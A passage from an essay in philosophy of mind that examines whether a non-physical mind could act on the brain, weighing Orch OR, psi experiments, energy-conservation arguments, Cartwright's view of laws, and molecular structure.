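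At one impulse per second, that is more than four and a half hours of recording. The calculation also assumes that the experimenter knows the baseline exactly. If they have to measure it by comparing impulses with and without the intention, they need about 33,000 of each. Detecting a rise from 0.30 to 0.40 against a known baseline would take only about 170 trials, while detecting a rise to 0.301 would take 1.65 million.

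Physiologists have made many recordings from synapses, but they have hardly ever compared release rates with a person's intentions, so the lack of reports of a one-point shift is almost no evidence against one.

A shift this small would be negligible at one synapse. But if a million synapses each receive one impulse, it raises the expected number of releases from 300,000 to 310,000, while the standard deviation due to chance is only about 460. A mind could thus have a large effect through biases that are practically undetectable at any single synapse.

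In principle, someone who recorded from all those synapses could spot the extra releases immediately, but interpreting them would be difficult. Release probability depends on calcium levels and recent activity, which change for ordinary reasons when a person prepares to move. To attribute the extra releases to the mind, the experimenter would need to know the release probability expected from known physics for those synapses at that moment, and nobody can calculate this to within one percentage point.

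### Minds and random-number generators

Machines that produce random bits avoid the problem of the unknown baseline. Many use quantum events such as radioactive decay to generate zeros and ones in equal proportions. In a typical experiment, a participant tries to make the machine produce more ones. Detecting a shift in the proportion of ones from 0.500 to 0.501 would take about two million bits, which a machine generating a thousand bits per second would produce in 33 minutes.

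Parapsychologists have run hundreds of these experiments. Holger Bösch, Fiona Steinkamp and Emil Boller combined 380 of them in a 2006 meta-analysis and found a statistically significant but very small effect. Smaller studies tended to report larger effects, a common sign that researchers have left disappointing results unpublished. Bösch, Steinkamp and Boller simulated such selective publication and found that it could in principle produce the whole pattern. Dean Radin and colleagues replied that selective reporting was an implausible explanation. They also argued that the effect per bit could differ between short and long experiments, in which case the pattern would not be evidence of missing studies.

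Attempts to repeat the findings are more informative than this dispute because researchers planned them in advance. In 2000, laboratories in Princeton, Freiburg and Giessen reported trying to replicate earlier Princeton results with 227 participants. The deviations were in the intended direction, but they were about a tenth of the size found earlier and not statistically persuasive. In 2018, Markus Maier and colleagues used a quantum generator to choose between pleasant and unpleasant pictures for 12,571 people. The data were about ten times as probable if participants had no influence as if they had the effect the researchers hypothesized.

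Some authors still treat the effect as established. Burns builds it into her model, and Williams (2023) appeals to such data in a reply to Carroll. The evidence is too weak for this. But the failures don't refute Eccles, who could say that a mind influences only its own brain. According to Summhammer, this might be so because the brain holds the information on which a choice depends. Anyone who says this must add a condition to the altered Born rule to pick out the right brain, and must give up the only systematic data that might have supported the rule.

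### Collapse by gravity

Penrose started from a question about mathematical reasoning rather than free will. He argued from Gödel's incompleteness theorems that human mathematicians can see truths that no computer program could derive, and concluded that the brain must use some process that no computer can simulate. Many logicians and philosophers reject this argument, partly because it assumes that human reasoning is consistent. Since known physics appears to be computable, Penrose looked for the process in the collapse of quantum states, a part of physics that is still unsettled.

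His account of collapse begins with general relativity, in which mass curves space and time. If an object is in a superposition of two places, space and time must be in a superposition of two shapes. Penrose argues that such a state has no precisely defined energy and is therefore unstable, like a radioactive nucleus. Its lifetime is roughly

τ ≈ ħ/E_G

where E_G measures how much the gravitational fields of the two alternatives differ. For an electron, E_G is so small that the superposition could last longer than the age of the universe. For a visible object, it would end almost instantly.

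Hameroff suggested that the relevant superpositions occur in microtubules, hollow protein tubes about 25 nanometres wide that give cells their shape and carry materials around inside them. They consist of a protein called tubulin, which on this theory can be in a superposition of two states. When enough tubulin is involved for long enough, gravity collapses the superposition and a conscious moment occurs. Penrose and Hameroff call this orchestrated objective reduction, or Orch OR. Hameroff (2012), in *How quantum brain biology can rescue conscious free will*, links the moments to brain rhythms of about 40 cycles per second, which makes each one 25 milliseconds long. The energy required is then

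E_G = 1.05 × 10⁻³⁴ ÷ 0.025 ≈ 4.2 × 10⁻³³ joules

This energy is about as small as the one in Clarke's calculation, but it only sets how long the superposition lasts, so it doesn't have to push anything.

By a rough calculation, a carbon nucleus in a superposition of two places about one nuclear width apart has an E_G of about 10⁻⁴⁷ joules. Reaching 4.2 × 10⁻³³ joules therefore takes about 4 × 10¹⁴ such nuclei, or some 50 billion tubulin molecules. Penrose and Hameroff estimate about 20 billion, spread over many thousands of nerve cells.

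Orch OR would be new physics. The perfect calculator in the forecast test uses the Core Theory, which doesn't include gravitational collapse, and if Penrose is right that the outcomes of collapse are non-computable, no program could predict them. But the collapse law would be the same for a rock as for a brain. It depends on mass and position and has no term for anything mental, so physical causes could still suffice for everything that happens. Strong emergence would require a power that begins only when matter forms a brain, and Orch OR doesn't propose one.

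Carroll adds that the theory explains why experience exists in the same way as other physical accounts. Its supporters might disagree, since *Conscious active inference II* describes collapses in non-living matter as "proto-conscious" events, which brings the theory close to panpsychism. But the link between collapse and experience is an extra assumption, and a physicist could accept gravitational collapse without it.

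### Warm, wet microtubules

A superposition in a microtubule has to last 25 milliseconds without being destroyed by interactions with its surroundings, a process called decoherence. The physicist Max Tegmark calculated in 2000 how quickly decoherence would happen. He got around 10⁻²⁰ seconds for a nerve cell in a superposition of firing and not firing, in which about a million sodium ions are in a superposition of being inside and outside the cell. He got 10⁻¹³ seconds for a superposition in a microtubule, which is too short by a factor of 250 billion.

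Scott Hagan, Hameroff and Jack Tuszyński replied in 2002 that Tegmark's calculation did not describe Orch OR. He had assumed a disturbance in a superposition of two places 24 nanometres apart along the tube, whereas in Orch OR the nuclei are displaced by only about their own width. They also objected that his formula makes superpositions last longer at higher temperatures, contrary to experience. With a smaller displacement and other corrections, they calculated that superpositions would last 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ seconds.

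Even the longer of these times is 250 times too short. Hagan and colleagues made up the difference by supposing that charged particles and ordered water around the microtubule shield it, which they thought could lengthen the time by another factor of a thousand. They showed that Tegmark's estimate does not rule out Orch OR, but their own estimate depends on favourable conditions that nobody has demonstrated in a living cell. *Transient entanglement in minimal open XXZ spin chains*, a recent theoretical study, still describes decoherence as the strongest objection to the theory.

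### Waiting for radiation under a mountain

Physicists have also tested gravitational collapse. In Lajos Diósi's version of the idea, the collapse constantly jostles charged particles, which should then give off faint radiation. Sandro Donadi and colleagues looked for this radiation with a germanium detector in Italy's Gran Sasso laboratory, under about 1,400 metres of rock that blocks most cosmic rays. In 2021 they reported no more radiation than known sources could explain.

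The predicted amount of radiation depends on how widely the mass of each nucleus is spread. A wider spread means weaker radiation and slower collapse. The most natural choice is the spread of the nucleus's own wave function, which is about 0.005 nanometres in the cold germanium crystal. Donadi and colleagues found that the spread must be at least 0.054 nanometres, which rules out that choice.

This limit creates a difficulty for Orch OR. Hagan and colleagues lengthened the decoherence time by making the displacement tiny. But if each nucleus's mass is spread over 0.054 nanometres, moving it by the width of a nucleus hardly changes its gravitational field. E_G per nucleus falls by a factor of about 10¹², and a 25-millisecond collapse would require around 10²³ tubulin molecules, at least a thousand times as many as a brain contains. Displacing the atoms by about their own width would reduce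 the number to roughly 10¹⁵. But the decoherence time is inversely proportional to the displacement, so it would shrink by a factor of about 20,000.

In 2022, Maaneli Derakhshani and colleagues, including Diósi, compared Orch OR with the Gran Sasso limit and judged the theory's simplest version highly implausible. Penrose can reply that he never adopted Diósi's equation and that his kind of collapse need not produce radiation. The experiment would then not count against his proposal, but without an equation of its own, the proposal makes few testable predictions.

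### Rats under anaesthetic

Supporters of Orch OR rely more on evidence from anaesthesia. Anaesthetic gases switch off consciousness while leaving much of the brain's other activity intact, so the molecules they act on may be the ones that matter for consciousness. Wiest (2025) argues in *A quantum microtubule substrate of consciousness is experimentally supported* that those molecules include tubulin.

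In 2024, Sana Khan, Wiest and colleagues reported giving rats epothilone B, a drug that enters the brain and stabilises microtubules, before exposing them to the anaesthetic isoflurane. Treated rats took an average of 69 seconds longer to lose the righting reflex, the tendency of an animal on its back to turn over. The difference was 1.9 times the typical variation between measurements, a large effect by the usual standards. Linganna and colleagues found in 2015 that patients who had received a microtubule-binding drug were slightly resistant to anaesthetic, which hints at a similar effect in people.

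If the rat result holds up, it is evidence that microtubules help determine how isoflurane works. Orch OR predicts this, as Wiest says, but so does any theory on which nerve cells need healthy microtubules to work normally. Microtubules carry supplies to synapses, and a drug that stabilises them could alter a cell's response to isoflurane by classical means. The result therefore does little to favour a quantum theory over a classical one.

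There is also strong evidence for other targets. In 2003 Rachel Jurd and colleagues reported that changing a single amino acid in a receptor for GABA, the main transmitter that quiets nerve cells, greatly weakened the effects of the anaesthetics etomidate and propofol in mice. Different anaesthetics may work in different ways, so this doesn't exclude a role for tubulin, but it does show that anaesthesia doesn't always depend on microtubules alone.

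### Quantum effects in cells and in consciousness

Some quantum effects in microtubules are real. In 2024 Nathan Babcock and colleagues reported that tubulin assembled into microtubules re-emits a larger share of the ultraviolet light it absorbs than separate tubulin molecules do. They explained this as superradiance, in which many light-absorbing groups act together. The effect occurs at room temperature, which counts against the idea that warmth destroys every collective quantum effect in a cell. But the emission lasts only a few nanoseconds, about one ten-millionth as long as a conscious moment in Orch OR. It also involves electrons sharing the energy of absorbed light, so it is not evidence for or against superpositions of displaced nuclei.

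*Dimensional convergence at the nanoscale* proposes a test of whether anaesthetics work by disrupting such effects. If they do, ordinary doses should reversibly weaken the cooperative glow, and stronger anaesthetics should weaken it more. Aarat Kalra and colleagues had already found in 2023 that etomidate and isoflurane reduce the distance that light energy travels along a microtubule. This gives the idea some support, but an anaesthetic that binds to tubulin could easily change its optical properties and still cause unconsciousness in some other way.

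Wiest goes further and claims direct evidence of large-scale entanglement in living human brains. He relies on brain scans by Christian Kerskens and David López Pérez, who reported in 2022 unusual magnetic signals that followed the heartbeat and were related to wakefulness and short-term memory. They inferred entanglement indirectly, by arguing that a classical process could not have produced the signals. Other researchers would have to repeat the scans and exclude ordinary effects of blood flow before the results could support Wiest's claim. *Conscious active inference II*, a review sympathetic to Orch OR, still lists the existence of a large-scale quantum state of microtubules in living animals among the points the theory's supporters need to establish.

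Reviewers outside the Orch OR group are more sceptical. *Quantum-Inspired and Non-Classical Approaches to Consciousness* concludes that quantum theories of the brain remain largely theoretical, and cites an objection by Bernard Baars and David Edelman that nearly all cells, including plant cells, contain microtubules. An Orch OR theorist can reply that only nerve cells organise their microtubules in the right way, but then that organisation provides much of the explanation. *Quantum theories of consciousness* finds that much of the recent discussion relies on borrowed terminology and offers little evidence or detail about mechanisms.

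The cleanest experiments would change a quantum property without changing the chemistry. Isotopes of an element nearly allow this, because they react almost identically but can differ in nuclear spin. The physicist Matthew Fisher has proposed that the spins of phosphorus nuclei, protected inside clusters of calcium phosphate, could stay entangled for hours or even days and affect transmitter release. Lithium might disturb these spins, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites animal studies in which different lithium isotopes had different effects. Xenon is an anaesthetic gas, so its isotopes allow a test closer to consciousness. In 2018 Na Li and colleagues found that mice needed roughly 40 per cent more xenon to lose the righting reflex when the isotopes had nuclear spin than when they did not.

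Differences in mass between the isotopes poorly explain the xenon result. The two isotopes with spin are both lighter than the two without it, but they required similar doses to each other despite their different masses. If other laboratories confirm the finding, nuclear spin probably affects how xenon causes unconsciousness. Such an effect would still be ordinary quantum mechanics, without gravitational collapse or a mind biasing the outcomes.

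## Does conservation of energy exclude mental causes?

Many philosophers think that conservation of energy already rules out a non-physical mind that moves matter, so proposals like Eccles's don't need testing. They argue that because the total amount of energy never changes, nothing can set an ion moving unless the energy comes from somewhere. Daniel Dennett wrote in 1991 that this conflict with physics is "widely regarded as the inescapable and fatal flaw of dualism", the view that the mind is not physical. Pitts (2019), in *Conservation Laws and the Philosophy of Mind*, quotes the passage and argues that the objection fails.

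### The objection in full

A careful version of the objection has five steps:

1. To raise an arm, a non-physical mind must change how some matter in the brain moves.
2. This changes the energy or the momentum of that matter.
3. The mind has no energy or momentum of its own to hand over, so nothing loses what the matter gains.
4. But the total energy and momentum of physical things never change.
5. So a non-physical mind does not move matter.

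The objection must appeal to conservation of momentum as well as energy, because a mind might change a particle's direction without changing its speed, as Descartes supposed. When a magnet deflects a passing electron, the magnet recoils and total momentum is conserved, but a non-physical mind would have nothing that could recoil. Cucu and Pitts (2019), in *How Dualists Should (Not) Respond to the Objection from Energy Conservation*, note that philosophers discuss momentum less often than energy, although it poses the same problem.

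Some versions of the objection don't depend on conservation. If every cause of motion transfers energy and non-physical things have none, then interactionism is false whether or not energy is conserved, as Montero observed. The version above needs conservation because a mind might create energy from nothing, and only the fourth step rules that out. White (2017), in *Conservation Laws and Interactionist Dualism*, credits an argument of this kind to the philosopher Ole Koksvik.

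### Where conservation comes from

In 1918 the mathematician Emmy Noether proved a theorem that explains why energy and momentum are conserved. A system's energy stays constant if the laws governing it are the same at all times, and its momentum stays constant if they are the same in all places.

If gravity were one per cent weaker at night, someone could pump a tonne of water up a 100-metre tower every night and let it run down through a turbine every day. Each cycle would yield about 9,800 joules more than the pumping used. Energy would not be conserved, because the law of gravity would depend on the time of day.

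Noether's theorem covers theories that physicists can derive from a Lagrangian, a formula *L* that is usually the kinetic energy minus the potential energy. Today's fundamental theories have this form. The energy then changes at the rate

dE/dt = −∂L/∂t

The right-hand side measures how *L* would change over time if every position and speed stayed fixed. It is zero when the laws do not depend on time. Noether also proved a converse, that if energy and momentum are conserved, the laws are the same at all times and places.

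Modern physics is about fields, so conservation holds separately in every small region. If ρ is the energy per unit of volume and **J** is the flow of energy, then

∂ρ/∂t + ∇·**J** = 0

The second term is the net flow of energy out of each point, so the equation means that the energy in a region changes only by what crosses its boundary. Energy cannot vanish from the left side of a brain and reappear on the right without passing through the space between. This rules out one old interactionist reply, that a gain in one place might be balanced by a loss somewhere else.

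An outside influence adds a source term, *s*, for the energy it supplies at each point:

∂ρ/∂t + ∇·**J** = s

Conservation fails exactly where and when *s* is not zero. The philosopher Mario Bunge feared that physics, chemistry, biology and even economics would collapse if minds moved matter. Pitts replies that a small source in a few brains would not affect steam engines or stars, and that engineers routinely use equations with source terms.

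### A ball on a spring

Consider a ball on a spring of stiffness *k*, where *x* is the ball's distance from its resting point and *v* is its velocity. Now add a force F(t) that is on nobody's list of forces and that comes and goes:

mass × acceleration = −kx + F(t)

The energy of the ball and spring is E = ½mv² + ½kx². It changes at the rate

dE/dt = F(t) × v

Suppose the stiffness is 40 newtons per metre and the ball swings 10 centimetres to either side, so *E* is 0.2 joules. The extra force then pushes with 2 newtons while the ball moves 5 centimetres in the same direction. This raises *E* to 0.3 joules and widens the swing to about 12 centimetres. *E* is constant before the push and constant again after it.

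A constant push would be compatible with conservation of energy. Gravity pulls steadily on a hanging ball, for example, and changes in potential energy offset the energy it adds or removes. If *F* is constant, the total E − Fx is constant too. If *F* varies, the total changes at the rate −x × dF/dt. A mind's push would have to vary, because decisions start and end.

Pitts makes the same point with a weight that falls under gravity of changing strength. The outside influence appears in the equation for the weight but has no energy of its own. F(t) also exerts a force without having energy, though White finds it hard to see how anything could. Physicists who met such a force in a laboratory would look for a hidden source, such as a magnet, and the energy would balance once they included it in the calculation. According to the interactionist, they would find no such source in a brain.

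### Does the objection assume its conclusion?

A system's energy stays constant if nothing outside the system acts on it. Interactionists claim that something outside does act on the brain, so citing conservation against them assumes that they are wrong. Interactionists made this reply in eighteenth-century Germany, and Edward Averill and B. F. Keating revived it in 1981.

Pitts thinks the converse of Noether's theorem makes the argument from conservation even more circular. If energy and momentum are conserved everywhere, any mental influence must be the same at all times and places. But a decision to raise an arm would act on one brain at one moment, so under conservation it can have no influence at all. Conservation therefore comes close to implying that physics is complete, so nobody can be surer that energy is conserved in brains than that minds do not act there.

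The converse also counts against interactionists who try to preserve conservation of energy. Lowe once suggested that a mind might act by altering physical constants, similar to the context-dependent masses and charges that Carroll describes. Cucu and Pitts reply that constants that vary with time and place break the symmetries that conservation requires.

The argument from conservation of energy is circular if it treats conservation as an axiom that a theory of mind must respect. A physicalist can instead present conservation as a regularity that scientists have tested for nearly two centuries without finding an exception.

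### What the tests cover

Koksvik points out that all the evidence for conservation of energy comes from physical systems. He takes this to support the claim the physicalist needs, that energy is conserved among physical things. Horowitz, in *The Law of Conservation of Mass and Energy Is Unwarranted*, argues instead that if scientists have only observed physical things interacting with one another, they have no evidence about what happens when something non-physical is also involved.

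Koksvik is right about the ordinary cases. Physicists have confirmed that energy and momentum are conserved in collisions between every kind of particle in the brain, and chemists have confirmed that energy is conserved in the kinds of reaction the brain depends on. The calorimeter experiments extended the result for energy to whole animals and people. White objects that nobody has traced all the exchanges of energy in a brain while a person makes a decision, which is where an interactionist would expect a discrepancy.

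The discrepancy could be minute. Opening one sodium channel in a nerve cell takes very roughly 10⁻¹⁹ joules, and a brain uses about 20 joules every second. A mind that opened a million channels per second would add about one part in 200 trillion to that. The philosopher of physics Jeremy Butterfield makes the general point that such gains might be too small to measure, but calls this a weak defence because interactionists still have to show that the gains are likely to be small.

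Pitts argues that brains warrant a separate test of energy conservation and toothbrushes don't, because philosophers have serious arguments that experience is not physical, whereas nobody has a serious argument that toothbrushes have souls. That difference justifies asking for the test. The existing evidence still has some value, since brains consist of the same ions and molecules that scientists have tested elsewhere. Its value depends on how likely those ions are to behave differently in a brain.

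### A harder problem from gravity

A few interactionists, including Ulrich Mohrhoff and Robin Collins, say that conservation has already failed. In an expanding universe, light from distant galaxies loses energy and nothing obviously gains it. Carroll himself says that energy is not conserved in general relativity. *General Relativity, Mental Causation, and Energy Conservation* (2019) points out that he therefore cannot use conservation to support his claim that non-physical mental causes would overthrow modern physics. (His main argument, from the Core Theory, does not use it.)

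Pitts argues that general relativity actually makes things worse for interactionists. Einstein's equation has the form

curvature of space and time = constant × energy and momentum of matter

The left-hand side of Einstein's equations satisfies the Bianchi identity, which has the same form as the local conservation equation without a source. The right-hand side must then satisfy it too. A physicist can add an outside force F(t) to the equation for a spring and still solve it, but adding an outside influence on matter in general relativity makes the two sides disagree unless the influence is zero or takes a very special form. Pitts finds that the simplest kind of influence, a single number at each point, must be the same throughout space and time. Because a human mind would act only in some places and at some times, its influence would have to be zero. He leaves open whether more complicated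 influences face the same result.

This objection derives a contradiction from Einstein's equation, which has independent support, instead of simply assuming that nothing outside the physical world affects matter. An interactionist could avoid the contradiction by saying that the mental influence also curves space and time, but then the influence would have energy. Alternatively, they could say that Einstein's equation is slightly wrong in brains. No measurement could exclude that, because 10⁻¹⁹ joules has the gravity of about 10⁻³⁶ kilograms, a millionth of the mass of an electron.

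### Energy that belongs to the mind

In a 1988 book, W. D. Hart proposes that the mind has its own energy, much as Victorian believers in "nervous energy" did. On this view, the mind loses the 0.1 joules that the ball on the spring gains. Physicists have defended conservation in a similar way before. In the 1920s, they found that energy seemed to go missing when certain radioactive nuclei emitted electrons. Niels Bohr was prepared to give up conservation, but in 1930 Wolfgang Pauli proposed that an unseen particle carried the energy away. Experimenters detected this particle, the neutrino, in 1956. White suggests that if a brain's energy regularly changed during some mental event, and nothing around it could explain the change, scientists could reasonably attribute the change to the mind.

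Pitts replies that energy is a mathematical quantity in a theory, so talk of mental energy is meaningless until someone supplies the equations. He also thinks the converse of Noether's theorem excludes mental energy. The demand for equations is reasonable, but the argument from Noether needs more support. Her theorem requires laws that don't vary with time, and a mind could change constantly while obeying such laws, as a moving magnet does. However, a mind with a location, an energy and fixed equations of motion looks very much like a new field, and anyone who proposes such a field must explain why it acts only in brains.

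Vicente (2006), in *On the Causal Completeness of Physics*, imagines a version that would be harder to notice, in which ordinary energy turns into "odd-energy" when nerve cells fire and turns back a moment later to move an arm. A physicist would see energy disappear and return after a short delay. Vicente replies that scientists find ordinary exchanges of energy everywhere and no trace of these delays. That is good evidence against long delays or large amounts of energy, but scientists would have missed a brief disappearance of 10⁻¹⁹ joules.

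### Redistributing energy

Broad proposed in 1925 that the mind decides when some of the brain's chemical energy will turn into movement, without adding or removing any energy. His proposal contradicts one of the two assumptions Gibb found in Papineau's argument, namely that nothing can redistribute energy and momentum without supplying some.

White sees a difficulty with momentum. A mind that changes where energy goes will usually have to change the speed or direction of some particles, and nothing else would recoil to conserve momentum. But some changes would conserve it. If two identical balls collide head-on at equal speeds, they can fly apart along any line without changing the total energy or momentum, as long as they leave in opposite directions at their original speeds. A mind that only chose the line would violate neither conservation law. Summhammer's proposal about colliding ions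 relies on this freedom.

The mind would still violate physical laws. For ordinary balls, the forces between them determine the line, so a mind that chose a different one would violate the laws governing those forces. For quantum particles, a mind that repeatedly picked the useful direction would violate the Born rule and the second law of thermodynamics, as it does in Summhammer's model.

Dimitrijević (2019), in *Causal closure of the physical, mental causation, and physics*, accepts that a mind would break the second law. He compares the mind to Maxwell's demon, an imaginary creature that guards a gap between two chambers of gas. The demon makes one chamber hot and the other cold, without doing any work, by letting fast molecules through one way and slow ones the other. Chance almost never produces such order. If each of 100 molecules is equally likely to be in either chamber, they will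 all be in the left one about once in 10³⁰ tries.

Physicists have argued that the demon must create at least as much disorder, or entropy, as it removes, when it measures the molecules or erases its memory. John Earman and John Norton objected in the 1990s that these arguments work only if the demon is itself a physical system that obeys the second law. Dimitrijević infers that a non-physical mind need not create this entropy. He suggests that such a mind changes the probabilities of different brain states, so that events in separate nerve cells coincide far more often than they otherwise would. One merit of his proposal is that physiologists could look for these coincidences by recording from many cells at once. But although the proposal conserves energy, it requires the statistical laws of physics to fail inside brains.

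### Permitting instead of pushing

Gibb herself rejects the other assumption in Papineau's argument, that a non-physical thing can make a difference only by changing the amount or distribution of energy or momentum.

Gibb's example is a barrier that protects a vase from a thrown rock. Someone presses a button that destroys the barrier, and the rock smashes the vase. Pressing the button gave the rock no energy, but without it the vase would have survived. She calls this double prevention, because pressing the button prevents the barrier from preventing the break.

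She thinks desires can work this way. Kate wants to brush some hair from her eye, but she also wants to keep still. A nerve cell is about to make her arm rise. Her desire to keep still would have stopped the movement, but her stronger desire to brush the hair away cancels that desire first, so one mental event acts on another and neither acts on matter.

Without the stronger desire, the desire to keep still would block the nerve cell, which would change the energy or momentum of something in the brain. Gibb answers that this never occurs, because the brain activity that leads to the movement always causes the stronger desire too.

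Gibb's account is consistent with conservation of energy, but no experiment could support it over a theory without the two desires. On her account, a desire to keep still has the power to stop an arm but never does so. Someone who knew nothing about Kate's desires could therefore correctly calculate from the physics of her brain that the arm would rise. This means Gibb's theory passes the forecast test as easily as epiphenomenalism does.

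Lowe's account has the same weakness. Traced backwards, the nerve signals behind a movement branch like a tree, and if physics is the only explanation, it seems a coincidence that so many branches meet in one useful movement. Lowe holds that a decision explains why they meet without acting on any one of them. But if the earlier signals already determine the movement, including the decision doesn't change any prediction.

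### Does physics imply completeness?

In *Causation in Physics & in Physicalism*, Tiehen uses double prevention to argue that no set of physical facts implies completeness. In his example, a cue ball knocks another ball into a pocket. A non-physical substance, ectoplasm, is about to stop the second ball, but another non-physical substance, "prevectoplasm", stops the ectoplasm first. Every physical fact and law is the same as in a world with neither substance, and energy is conserved. Without the prevectoplasm, the ball would not have reached the pocket, so Tiehen counts the prevectoplasm as one of the causes of the ball going in.

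Whether the example works depends on what a cause is. Tiehen thinks a cause is something that makes a difference to what happens. Some philosophers think a cause must pass on energy or another conserved quantity, and on their view the prevectoplasm causes nothing. Tiehen also grants that completeness follows if we add the premise that the world contains nothing beyond the physical facts, but that premise is physicalism.

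He is right that completeness does not logically follow from physics, but this affects only completeness as a claim about causes. Papineau also words it in terms of laws and chances, without mentioning causes. That version remains true in his example, because the earlier physical state and the physical laws still determine where the ball goes. Strongly emergent powers that moved ions would make both versions false.

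Vicente also finds no law or set of laws that implies completeness, and concludes that the case for it has to be inductive. He thinks conservation laws make the induction easier to assess. Physicalists and emergentists can look at the same experiments and disagree about whether every effect had a physical cause, because the meaning of "cause" is unclear. They have less room to disagree about whether some energy was unaccounted for.

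### What conservation adds to the case

Energy conservation in brains follows from the Core Theory's equations if they hold there, but there is no independent reason to expect it if a mind changes those equations. Conservation therefore adds no further evidence against mental causes once the experiments supporting the equations have been counted.

Checking whether energy is conserved is useful because it can reveal a force whose nature nobody knows. Pauli inferred the neutrino from missing energy 26 years before anyone detected one. Similarly, a physiologist would not need a theory of minds to notice that a nerve cell had gained energy from no known source. Such checks count strongly against mental forces that transfer a lot of energy, weakly against forces that only open a few ion channels, and not at all against a mind that chooses among outcomes with the same energy and momentum. To exclude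 that kind of mind, physicalists need evidence that particles in brains obey the same equations and probabilities as particles elsewhere.

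## Do laws tested on small systems hold in molecules and brains?

Physicists confirmed the Core Theory on a few particles at a time, in controlled conditions, and Carroll's argument requires the theory's equation to hold in a warm, living brain. Nancy Cartwright, whose account of physical laws Goff adopts, thinks conclusions like this go well beyond the evidence.

### Laws that work behind shields

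In *Comments on to P. Anderson's Review of The Dappled World*, Cartwright thinks the evidence supports quantum mechanics only where its models fit. Physicists have a limited stock of these models, such as one that treats a solid as a perfectly regular lattice of atoms. To make precise predictions, they have to fit a model to every factor that matters and remove or shield against everything else. The theory has proved reliable where they can do this. Cartwright doesn't claim that a single theory of everything conflicts with the evidence, only that it is "badly supported by it".

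In *How the Laws of Physics Still Lie*, an interview with Walmsley, Cartwright gives the example of a pin stuck between floorboards. A magnet will probably get it out, but nobody calculates the pin's path from the laws of magnetism. People rely on the much cruder fact that magnets attract pins, so their success does little to confirm that an exact law covers the pin. Walmsley objected that the lack of a model doesn't show that the laws fail. Cartwright agreed but said the question is "how big an induction you want to make".

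The philosopher Peter Lipton distinguishes two ways the world could be such a patchwork. Different regions might have different laws, or some regions might have no laws at all. A believer in strongly emergent consciousness needs only the first, milder version, with an extra law that applies in brains.

Cartwright is right about the pin, but her point about shields is weaker than it looks, because physicists know what most of their shields keep out. The metal foil in the torsion-balance experiments blocked electric forces, which the Core Theory describes. Experimenters often weaken a shield and check that the result changes by the amount they calculated. Some very large systems have no shield. The Sun contains about 10⁵⁷ particles, and models based on laboratory physics give the speed of sound through most of its interior to within about one per cent.

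Cartwright's own view also implies that the known forces act in the brain. Hoefer's *For Fundamentalism* notes that she explains the precise regularities physicists have found by the stable causal capacities of things. A sodium ion would keep such capacities inside a nerve cell, so electric fields would still push it there. Cartwright leaves open whether something else pushes it as well. Evidence from the Sun can't settle that question, because the Sun is large but not organised like a brain.

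### What context changes

In *Physics, Determinism, and the Brain* (2020), the cosmologist George Ellis argues that microphysics makes events in the brain possible but does not determine them. He emphasises the brain's organisation. The equation for an ion in a nerve cell includes terms for its surroundings, such as the voltage across the membrane and the state of nearby channels (protein pores that let ions through). Learning changes the connections between cells, which changes those terms. Ellis accepts that the microscopic state fixes what happens over periods too short for those connections to change, but denies that it does so over longer periods.

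Ellis similarly argues in *The Causal Closure of Physics in Real World Contexts* (2020) that microphysics alone cannot account for properties of solids such as electrical conductivity. He quotes the philosopher Robert Bishop, who uses the example of a fluid heated from below. The fluid organises itself into rolling currents, which then restrict how each molecule can move. Bishop concludes that the laws of particles supply only some of the conditions for what happens, and the context supplies the rest.

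Ellis's paper on the brain includes an exchange with the physicist Carlo Rovelli, who replies that the context consists of particles too. Rovelli imagines two planets with slightly different rules of chess. On one, players may castle after moving the king. The rules affect where the pieces go, but the players on the two planets must remember different rules, so their synapses must differ. Rovelli concludes that a difference in context always comes with a microscopic difference.

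Rovelli's reply is convincing on whether the forecast test would succeed. The perfect calculator's starting data include every channel and even the air that carries a teacher's voice, so if the voice later rewires a synapse, the calculator predicts that too. Ellis and Rovelli also agree that context does not change the lower-level laws, so every ion obeys them on Ellis's account as well.

Ellis also argues from quantum chance. Physics gives only probabilities, and he asks why Rovelli's emails contained those particular words. But the version of completeness that covers chances doesn't require physics to explain that. Ellis also says that randomness lets higher levels "select preferred micro outcomes". If he means that a brain keeps useful random changes and discards the others, much as natural selection does with mutations, the probabilities don't have to change. If he means that the brain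 biases the random events themselves, he is proposing something like Eccles's theory, and the lower-level laws fail in brains.

### Where a molecule gets its shape

The philosopher Robin Hendry thinks strong emergence begins long before brains, in ordinary molecules. If he is right, physicists have already missed it once.

Ethanol, the alcohol in drinks, boils at 78 °C. Methoxymethane boils at −24 °C. Molecules of both contain two carbon atoms, six hydrogen atoms and one oxygen atom, joined in a different order. Chemists call such pairs isomers. To describe a molecule with the Schrödinger equation, one needs its Hamiltonian, an expression for the total energy:

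H = motion of nuclei + motion of electrons + electric forces between all pairs of particles

This expression is the same for both substances, because it lists the particles and their forces but doesn't specify which atom is next to which. Hendry calls it the resultant Hamiltonian. Chemists rarely solve it directly, because the mathematics is too hard. Instead they use the Born–Oppenheimer approximation, which relies on nuclei being thousands of times heavier than electrons and moving much more slowly. They fix the nuclei in one arrangement, calculate the energy of the electrons, and repeat this for other arrangements. A chemist who wants to study ethanol starts with the nuclei roughly where ethanol has them. Hendry calls the resulting expression a configurational Hamiltonian. He argues that chemists put the shape in by hand, and that the particles and their forces don't determine it even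 in principle.

The exact equation has no preferred direction, so its lowest-energy state has none either. A hydrogen chloride molecule has a positive end and a negative end, which chemists can measure. But in the exact lowest-energy state, the two ends point equally in every direction, so the average separation of charge is zero.

Franklin and Seifert (2024), in *The Problem of Molecular Structure Just Is The Measurement Problem*, reply that these puzzles are familiar from quantum mechanics in general. Some molecules come in left-handed and right-handed forms that are mirror images. For an isolated molecule of this kind, the state of lowest energy is

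(left + right)/√2

but chemists always find one form or the other, just as people always see a pointer in one position. Franklin and Seifert argue that any solution to the measurement problem, such as many worlds, pilot waves or physical collapse, will also explain why molecules show definite shapes. On some of these interpretations, an isolated molecule has no definite shape.

They also explain why ethanol in a bottle doesn't turn into methoxymethane. To tunnel from one isomer to the other, a molecule would usually have to break some bonds and form new ones, which is so improbable that the molecule keeps its original structure. In the forecast test, the calculator receives the molecule's actual state as well as its Hamiltonian, so it would predict that a molecule yeast made as ethanol will remain ethanol.

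Franklin and Seifert do not try to justify every shortcut that chemists take. Fortin and Lombardi (2021), in *Is the problem of molecular structure just the quantum measurement problem?*, call their claim too optimistic because solving the measurement problem would not be enough to solve the problem of molecular structure. One remaining complaint is that treating nuclei as fixed violates Heisenberg's uncertainty principle, because it puts each nucleus at rest in an exact position. According to *On the Quantum Theory of Molecules* (2024), Olimpia Lombardi and her coauthors have developed this complaint in the most detail.

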